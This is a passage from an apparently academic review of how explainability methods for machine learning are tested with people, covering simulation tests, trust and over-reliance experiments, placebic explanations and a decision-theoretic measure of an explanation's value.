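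A count from 2026 falls between the two. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from six meetings of three large conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. They had a large language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study, with little variation between meetings. Another 4% claimed to simulate a user study, with no human participants. By contrast, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

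The language model had access to more than the abstract, but its reliability on this question is uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The answers covered 20 questions, so that sample would contain only one or two about user studies. Because user studies are rare, even a small error rate could distort the 11% figure. If the model had wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers without a user study, and had missed none of the real ones, about two-fifths of that 11% would be false. The questions also asked what each paper claims, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one.

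| Count | Papers | How the reviewers looked for human testing | Share with human testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 17 relevant articles from a 2017 reading list | Read each article | 29% (4 of the 14 with something to evaluate) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text of every paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from many fields | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7%, a lower bound |
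| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | Had a language model answer questions about each paper | 11% |

The fall from 22% to 11% may not show a decline in user studies, because the two counts cover different conferences. Nauta and colleagues included meetings on computer vision, language and information retrieval. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions of papers from the 2025 meetings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language conference, 19% and 20% claimed a user study. These figures are close to the older 22%, though they come from small samples. The subject has also changed. Almost a third of the 617 papers are about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and almost a fifth are about mechanistic interpretability, where the intended reader is often another researcher.

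Roughly a tenth to a quarter of interpretability papers at the main machine learning conferences test interpretability with people. Including human-computer interaction conferences would raise the figure, since user studies are more common there, but neither Nauta and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues covered them. None of these percentages applies to workshop papers, including those at WHI, because Nauta and colleagues and Suh and colleagues excluded them and Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed conference papers.

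### How many studies there should be

A low share of papers testing with people is a problem only to the extent that the papers make claims about people. Miller and colleagues did not want a human experiment in every paper and accepted computed measures for early-stage methods. Nauta and colleagues also record arguments against relying on users. Experiments with crowd workers are hard to replicate and raise questions about pay. More seriously, people tend to prefer simple explanations that match what they expect, so a method can score well in a user study by hiding what the network does. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, participants may rate a saliency map that highlights the snow as poor, even though it is faithful. This is a good reason not to measure faithfulness by people's approval, but it does not justify leaving people out of the test when a paper claims they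 will understand the explanation or decide better with it.

People who use these methods seem to feel the lack of such evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had worked with post-hoc explanations. To check that their explanations were correct, 44% said they had compared them with expert knowledge and 12% had run a user study, while 24% had not checked. They had most often chosen a method because it was easy to implement. Some 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. Even so, about three-quarters said the explanations had helped them at least moderately. The sample is small, and people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

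Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize definitions and evaluation over developing more methods. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They answer that anyone could see whether a network's predictions had improved, while work on explanations has no such clear signal of progress. More user studies would provide one only if researchers measured comparable things.

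Many existing studies would not help much. Suh and colleagues found human evaluations in 128 papers, of which 13 do not report the number of participants and three give only an approximate number. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts, and some relied on two or three experts. In many papers, the evaluation amounted to asking participants which of two explanations was better when one was plainly defective, or whether they found the output explainable. Participants can say an output is explainable without being able to predict any of the model's outputs.

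## Whether people can predict what a model will do

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output, while asking them whether an explanation is clear records only their opinion. However, people can predict a model well for reasons unrelated to understanding it, so the scores are easy to misread.

### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a four-phase test of whether a method of explanation helps people understand a model, such as a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Participants first study 16 reviews, each with its true label and the network's output but no explanation. They then predict the network's output for 16 or 32 new reviews without looking back at the examples. Next, they study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations. Finally, they repeat their predictions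 for the same new reviews.

The method's score is the accuracy in the last phase minus the accuracy in the first round of predictions. A participant who gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 24 after them improves from 62.5% to 75%, a score of 12.5 percentage points. The first round is the condition without explanations. If the researchers reported only the 75%, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the explanations, because people can learn a lot about a network just by seeing its outputs.

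Participants see no explanations for the new reviews in either round, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, one of the methods tested, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around a single input, and its display includes the predicted output. Participants who saw that display for a test item could copy the answer. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies used the same items for explanation and testing.

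Participants can also score well without learning anything about the model, because most useful models are right most of the time. Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the explanations and gives each review its true label will match the network on those 80 and score 80%.

An explanation can also raise the score by making the reviews easier to judge. Suppose highlighted words help participants label 90% of reviews correctly instead of 70%, and their errors are unrelated to the network's. Their agreement with the network then rises from 62% to 74%, since both are right on 72% of reviews and both are wrong on another 2%. The participants gain these 12 points by judging film reviews better, without understanding the network any better.

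Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by balancing the test items. They used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the network had labelled half of each correctly. In a test of 32 reviews, a participant who always gives the true label matches the network on 16, no better than chance. Answering "positive" every time also scores 50%. To do better, a participant has to know something about when the network errs. However, errors make up half the test but only a fifth of ordinary cases, so the score does not measure how often people would predict the network correctly in everyday use.

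The trap could have affected this experiment because both networks were usually right. The film-review network was 81% accurate, and the second, which predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, was 83% accurate. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests of five explanation methods, giving 2,166 responses. They did both forward simulation and a version of counterfactual simulation, in which they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

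Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from an average of about 71%, across both kinds of test. A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by almost 10 points. Showing participants a combination of several methods did not improve accuracy significantly. On film reviews, the changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4.

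The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain of 5. The two successes could also be due to chance, since each was the only significant result in its set of ten comparisons. If none of the methods had worked and the comparisons were independent, each set would still have had a 40% chance of producing at least one such result. Practice could account for part of any gain, because participants saw the same examples and test items twice and no group repeated them without explanations. It probably accounted for little, since accuracy barely changed with most methods.

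An accurate explanation may not help people predict a model's output if it doesn't apply to the new input. For a positive review that began "A bittersweet film", a method called Anchor produced a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive output very likely. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the network's output became negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants with the new version. After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants predicted the new output correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

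### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two related sets of experiments varied the properties of explanations directly to find out what makes them hard to use, which comparisons of finished methods do not show. They are reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). To keep participants from relying on what they already knew, the researchers invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, with a different alien in every question. They wrote each explanation by hand as a decision set, which is a list of if-then rules. For example, a rule might be that the alien wants vegetables or grains on rainy weekends.

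The researchers varied the length of the list of rules from 2 to 10 lines and gave each outcome either 2 or 5 terms. They also varied how often the same conditions appeared and how many new concepts the participant had to handle. For instance, a list could define "coughing or checking the news" as "windy" and use "windy" in later rules, or repeat the whole phrase wherever it applied.

Narayanan and colleagues gave participants only a verification task, in which they checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues added a simulation task, in which participants made the recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether changing one condition would affect the answer. The table gives the average change in response time in seconds, first for recipes and then for medicines.

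| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people the most. Repeated conditions had little effect, and in the later experiments that effect was not statistically significant for either recipes or medicines. People were faster when the rules spelled everything out than when they used named concepts, which the researchers had expected to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make a list harder to scan.

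The comparison between concepts and lines is slightly uneven, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that did not apply. A new concept therefore added a step of reasoning, which an extra line often did not.

Accuracy changed much less than response time. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so participants probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Satisfaction mostly followed response time, with people rating the explanations that took them longer as harder to use. But the participants were crowd workers, who, as Lage and colleagues point out, earn more per hour when questions are quick. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the earlier experiments and only about two in five of the 900 in the later ones, so the results describe people who could already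 apply such rules.

The results give some support to counting lines as a measure of difficulty in functionally grounded evaluation. But a simple count can mislead, because defining a concept once may shorten the rules while making them slower to use. Difficulty also depends on the task. In the later experiments, people took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and got more of the counterfactual ones wrong.

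In these experiments, the rules were the whole system and stayed on the screen, so the results measure how much effort it takes to apply an explanation. They do not show whether an explanation teaches people anything about a model that makes its own predictions.

### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model fitted to real apartment sales and varied how much of it people could see. Their four experiments had 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants. In the first two, people practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

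People who saw the weights of the two-feature model simulated it best, as the researchers had predicted. They could have calculated the answer exactly, since the weights stayed on the screen. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model could have done the same, but they guessed worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw no weights. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses, but it held in both experiments. The eight-feature model meets Lipton's definition of simulatability, but most participants evidently did not do the arithmetic, and the extra numbers seem to have hindered them.

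On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to adopt its predictions. People who used a model made smaller errors than people without one, but they followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one.

In the third experiment, the researchers checked this with a measure called weight of advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate, the weight of advice is

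|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway towards the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had similar influence on people's estimates. Presenting the hidden model's predictions as those of a "Human Expert" made no significant difference.

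The researchers tested whether people corrected the model's mistakes by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model overprices this apartment because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It also adds $1,000 per square foot and subtracts $260,000, so its price is 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. Every group given a model made higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the weights stayed closest to the inflated price.

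The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. The evidence was more mixed for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the weights had no significant effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but the estimates of people who saw them were further from the actual sale price.

### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

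Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why people who could see the bathroom weight were worse at noticing when it produced an absurd price. One is information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook the apartment's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen or written down.

In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. For the unusual apartment, people who could see the weights tended to guess the model's inflated price, which may then have raised their own estimates. People who could not see the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people instead saw a price they had given before they learned of the model, and those who could see the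 weights no longer did worse.

In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and all of them used the two-feature model. Half saw a message in red that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who could not, as before. With the message, showing the weights made no significant difference for either apartment.

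The effect returned even though nobody had written down a guess of the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of the message fits the overload account, but the display held only two weights and a constant, which is not much information. The visible calculation may instead have made the price look well founded, and the message may have given people a reason to doubt it. The experiment cannot separate these accounts because it did not measure what people focused on. A difference that is significant without the message and not significant with it also does not prove that the message reduced the difference.

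In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but after they had used the model on earlier apartments. Those who had seen the two-feature model's weights gave estimates closer to its predictions. They seem to have started pricing apartments by the model's rule. If so, learning to simulate a model may also lead people to overlook what it leaves out.

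### How correct an explanation has to be

The visible weights described the apartment model exactly, but post-hoc explanations are usually approximations. Researchers often compare these explanations by computed measures of faithfulness, assuming that a more faithful explanation helps people more. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants by controlling how correct the explanations were.

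The participants saw curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. Each curve contained a peak or a valley 30 points long, and a supposed AI system put curves with the peak in class A and curves with the valley in class B. The random movements were about as large as the peak or valley, so people could not easily tell which bump mattered. A heat map over the curve was meant to mark the part that determined the class. In the fully correct condition, it covered the peak or valley, apart from some added noise. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley.

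Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They predicted how the system would classify 20 curves, learning its answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heat map could stay on the screen during the test because it showed where to look without revealing whether the answer was A or B. The system never made a mistake, so the researchers could not balance items it got right with items it got wrong. Instead, they chose a task in which participants could not work out the true answer from prior knowledge.

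Participants' average accuracy at predicting the system was 69% with fully correct heat maps, 63% at 85% correctness, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The 51 participants who saw fully correct heat maps split into two clusters, so few of them scored near the group's average. Of these participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heat maps thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the system, and even fully correct ones helped only some participants.

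The comparison between 100% and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, because the data were compatible both with no loss of accuracy and with a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. But at 70%, people were already only 4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall unless worse heat maps misled them. A steady decline to chance level would produce much the same pattern.

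Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether a 70% correct heat map is better or worse than no explanation. The map might contain too little information, or it might draw people's attention to the wrong bump.

This matters because explainability papers claim to test faithfulness far more often than they claim to have run a user study, as Moshkovitz and colleagues found. The experiment gives some reason to screen out very unfaithful explanations, since hardly any participants could use them. It gives much less reason to prefer one method to another for a slightly higher faithfulness score. Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that people can use an explanation, since more than half the participants with fully correct heat maps scored below 16 out of 20.

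The result also depends on the researchers' definition of correctness as overlap with a known region. Most papers instead estimate faithfulness by altering the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and recording how the model's output changes. Different versions of this test can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Nobody knows where current explanation methods would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%.

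### Explanations written by language models

People can use a language model's explanation of its own answer to predict its answers to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they do not, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Predictions are harder to score when the model writes longer texts, since nobody can guess the exact wording of a summary.

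Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether people could predict the language model GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They altered each of 50 questions in seven ways, for example by replacing "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Participants saw the original question and the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted its answer to the altered question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The explanations made their predictions more accurate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for newer models.

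The problem described earlier may apply here too. The researchers told participants to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own. But an explanation that mentions how fast a cheetah runs also helps participants work out the correct answer, and a model that is usually right will usually give that answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning about cheetahs rather than about the model.

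Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which makes these tests much cheaper. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models, and found that explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model had less to gain because it already predicted well without explanations.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from the original models did not help any of the five simulators, the models that made the predictions. After the original models were trained further, their explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that models' explanations help other models predict them. If the benefit depends this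 much on which model makes the predictions, researchers cannot assume that any of these models can substitute for a person.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

When people with an explanation predict a model's outputs on new, balanced items better than people without one, they have learned something about the model that applies beyond the examples they saw. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. In the experiment with curves, 40% of the people with 70% correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the system worked, although the whole group predicted its outputs barely better than chance.

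People can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works. Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern the system used. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct heat maps, 12 correctly described peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Others may have found a shortcut that worked on these curves but would fail on different ones. Rudin objects to explanations that reproduce a model's outputs by using different features, and the same objection applies to people's ideas about a model.

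The choice of test items also limits what a test can show. A good average score on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well people predict rare ones, where a mistaken idea of the model may matter most. A test with randomly chosen items could undervalue an explanation that reveals a serious but rare fault, since the fault would affect few of the answers.

People who use a model at work can already see its output and have to decide whether to accept it, so they rarely need to predict it. In the apartment experiments, the participants who were best at predicting the model's output were no better at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments than participants who couldn't see the model's weights, and they were worse at correcting its price for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

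## Whether explanations improve judgement

An explanation improves people's judgement if it leads them to accept more of a model's correct outputs or reject more of its wrong ones. Many studies instead measure whether people say the explanation helped, which is easier to collect.

### What a rating measures

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or whether it seems coherent and understandable to people, from its utility, or whether it helps them reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. Both differ from faithfulness. When participants never learn which of their decisions were right, they have little basis for knowing whether an explanation helped, so their helpfulness ratings mostly reflect plausibility rather than utility.

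Researchers can test how much ratings depend on an explanation's content by including a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this with chess in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They recruited people online who knew the rules and taught them the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants worked through up to ten practice puzzles, and when they made a wrong move, the program recommended the best one. One group received no explanation. A second read placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation had already implied. A third read "actionable" explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five test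 puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). On the test, the group given actionable explanations averaged 0.129, equivalent to solving a two-move puzzle without a mistake in 30 seconds. The group given placebic (empty) explanations averaged 0.102, equivalent to 48 seconds, and the group without explanations averaged 0.110, equivalent to about 41 seconds. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The placebic group had scored highest during practice, so its disadvantage appeared only when people had to solve puzzles without help.

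In the survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought the program explained its moves. Average ratings were slightly lower for the actionable explanations. The survey alone would have given no reason to prefer the explanations that taught the tactics over those that taught nothing.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers wanted. They expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but the data did not show this. They also predicted that people would like placebic and actionable explanations equally, and treated the lack of a significant difference in ratings as support. With about 30 people in each group, however, the survey could have missed a real difference. Before analysing the test scores, the researchers removed 163 of 371 attempts because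 the participant had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Some of these attempts may have come from people whom the explanations had failed to teach.

Asking people to rank explanations has the same limitation as asking them for ratings, and recent papers still rely on it. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method for language models that check claims against documents. CLUE finds passages in which the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, and instructs the model to refer to them when explaining its uncertainty. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from a plain instruction to the model and two from different versions of CLUE.

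According to the paper, participants ranked CLUE first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the plain instruction first 24% to 34% of the time. These shares add up to about 100%, so the CLUE figures appear to combine its two versions. If so, random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first two-thirds of the time. The 68% for overall quality is almost exactly that, and the 73% for helpfulness is only slightly higher. Agreement among participants was also only low or moderate. Of the two versions of CLUE, they slightly preferred the one that scored lower on a computed measure of faithfulness. The ranking is weak evidence that people like CLUE's explanations, and it provides no evidence about whether the explanations help people check facts better.

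### Trust and stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested whether people trust a model more when they hear that it is more accurate. Their experiments, which involved no explanations, show how easily other information can change how much people rely on a model.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people read about 40 real speed dates. For each date they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. These figures were true because the researchers had trained four models with those accuracies. They chose dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so every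 group received identical advice. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

People who were given a higher accuracy figure for the model switched to its answer more often and reported more trust in it. The effect shrank but did not disappear once they had seen the model's actual results. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the stated figure still had an effect after people saw the model get everything right, but at most a very small one after they saw it get only 55% right. A third experiment found that the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the stated figure.

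Since everyone received the same advice, the groups told it was 60% and 95% accurate could not both have been relying on it to the right degree, so more trust is not in itself a good result. If a study compares a display that has both an explanation and an accuracy figure with one that has neither, the figure alone could account for a difference in reliance.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in individual predictions did. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure. The analogies helped people understand the figure, but did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system or how well they performed with it.

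### Accepting right and wrong advice

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need one control group that has the model without the explanation and another that has no model, as in the apartment experiments. They also need the model's accuracy on its own, to see whether the person adds anything.

Suppose people and a model label film reviews as positive or negative, and each gets 80 of 100 right when working alone. The table gives invented results for people working with the model.

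| | Model without explanation | Model with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 84 |

The explanation leads people to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, so their accuracy stays at 84%. Acceptance rises from 80 recommendations to 88, which would look like a success in a study that measured only acceptance. But over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong recommendations, rises from 8 cases to 12. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one, as when a doctor accepts a model's false all-clear, the explanation has made the decisions worse.

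The comparison with the model alone matters most when the model is much more accurate than the people using it. If a model is right 95% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, an explanation that persuades them to accept every output will raise their accuracy to 95%, which the model would achieve without them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) observed that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the model alone outperformed both the people and the best team of person and model. The study therefore used a model about as accurate as its participants and tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which the team is more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

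The experiments used three datasets. On two of them, participants judged whether a book or beer review was positive. In the control condition, participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. In the other conditions, they also saw an explanation. Depending on the condition, it covered only the model's preferred label, covered both labels, switched between these two formats, or was written by an expert. Explaining both labels gives people reasons to doubt the model's choice as well as to accept it.

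Teams achieved complementary performance, but explanations did not improve it further. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed the two review tasks and estimated how much each kind of explanation changed accuracy. The estimates ranged from no change to a gain of 1 percentage point for book reviews, and from no change to a loss of 2 points for beer reviews, where explaining both labels produced the largest loss. The margins of error were about 1 point, so these experiments could have detected even a modest benefit.

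This resembles the result with unusual apartments, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. But explanations do not always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), the four researchers who developed CLUE, also tested how its explanations affect decisions, in an online experiment with 208 people. Each participant considered eight claims, four of which a language model had judged wrongly. For each claim, they chose to use the model's verdict or to "do more research", and could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

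One group saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, which the researchers generated with CLUE and lightly edited. A second group saw explanations of the verdict. The third saw explanations that only restated the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Verdict restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the model's verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
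| Used the model's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Average rating of helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

People rated both real explanations as more helpful than the restated verdict, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. The restated verdict was in effect a placebic explanation, since the same verdict and percentage appeared elsewhere on the screen. It still scored above the middle of the scale, and people in that group said they had used it in 34% of their decisions.

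Warren and colleagues suggest that people avoided over-reliance because they could check the evidence. Participants in the three groups said they used the evidence more often than any other source, except those who saw uncertainty explained, who said they used the explanation about as often. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without it. The choice between using a verdict and doing more research also does not measure accuracy, because someone who always chose more research would never accept a wrong verdict but would never finish a fact-check either.

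The explanations may have saved some effort. In the group with the restated verdict, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People with explanations read less but distinguished correct from wrong verdicts about as well as those without. That could help a fact-checker with many claims to check, but an explanation that misrepresented the documents would be more dangerous if people read less of them.

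These results agree with the wider literature. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). It combined 370 results on people making decisions with AI, about half of them from conditions with an explanation, and found that providing one did not significantly improve decisions. Explanations may still help in some settings and harm in others, so this average is a poor guide to any particular system. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues among the experiments that found little benefit. Its title warns that "proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading".

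### How much an explanation could help

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because people misread it, because it contained nothing useful, or because they were already deciding about as well as anyone could. Guo and colleagues proposed a way to tell these reasons apart, using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the facts are uncertain, to calculate how much improvement was possible.

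The researcher first specifies the decision: the actions a person can take, a, the possible facts, s, and a score for each combination, u(a, s). For a simple classification task, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher then imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each fact, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. With information V, the average score of this decision-maker is

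R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner part is the expected score of an action, given the information. The outer E averages over all possible cases. With no information about the individual case, the best policy is to take the same action every time, and its score is R(∅).

Let X stand for everything in the case itself, such as the text of a review. The theoretical value of explanation is

R(X) − R(∅)

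This formula does not include the explanation. The model computes its output from the case, and a method then computes the explanation from the case and that output. An ideal decision-maker who has the whole case could work out anything useful in the explanation, so the explanation cannot raise the best achievable score. Explanations can help only because people miss things in the case. The theoretical value is therefore an upper limit on how far any explanation could raise the score above that of always giving the same answer.

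Some of that value is already in people's decisions. If H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, the human-complementary value is

R(X) − R(H)

where R(H) is the best score an ideal decision-maker could achieve by looking only at those decisions. The part that the explanation Z could supply directly is R(H, Z) − R(H). Finally, the behavioural value is the difference an experiment actually finds between people's average scores with and without the explanation.

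For example, suppose estate agents have to say whether each apartment will sell above its asking price, and 60% do. Someone who always says yes is right 60% of the time, a score of 0.60. If the best possible use of the listings would score 0.90, the theoretical value is 0.30. Suppose the agents already score 0.82 without an explanation, and an ideal decision-maker who saw only their answers could do no better. An explanation could then add at most 0.08. If an ideal decision-maker who saw both the agents' answers and the explanation would score 0.83, the information in the explanation itself accounts for only 0.01 of that 0.08. The other 0.07 would have to come from the explanation directing the agents to details in the listing.

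Guo and colleagues applied this to the book and beer reviews from Bansal and colleagues, and to an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. For book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions had not already captured, except for the explanation of a single label for book reviews. This fits the small effects the experiments had found.

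Results were different for the hotel reviews. People judged them poorly without help, and the explanations supplied about 26% to 39% of the information missing from their decisions. Heat maps that highlighted the words behind the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error for the real and random heat maps overlap. Some of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. For example, any highlighting might have made people read the reviews more carefully. The decision-theoretic values alone would not show this, which is a reason to include a placebic condition as well.

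Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the poor results for book and beer reviews before anyone ran the study, but they already knew those results, so this does not test the method's predictions. The prediction is also based on how much useful information an explanation contains directly. They report that most of the potential benefit for hotel reviews came from helping people use information in the text, and an explanation with little direct value could still do that. The method is more convincing as a check on the task. If R(X) is barely above what people already achieve, the experiment cannot show that any explanation works, and researchers can find this out by first testing a few people without explanations.

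Another experiment applied the method to mechanistic interpretability, where the task was to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed the most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites feature vectors as combinations of a few active features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the decisions improved slightly when the list grew to five. A language model, not a person, made these decisions, so the experiment shows how the calculation works but not whether the explanations would help a human auditor.

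### Reasoning traces written for users

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A trace could help people find the step where the model went wrong, but its main purpose is to improve the answer, and a long block of text is hard to check. Schröppel (2026) therefore designed a trace format for human readers in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

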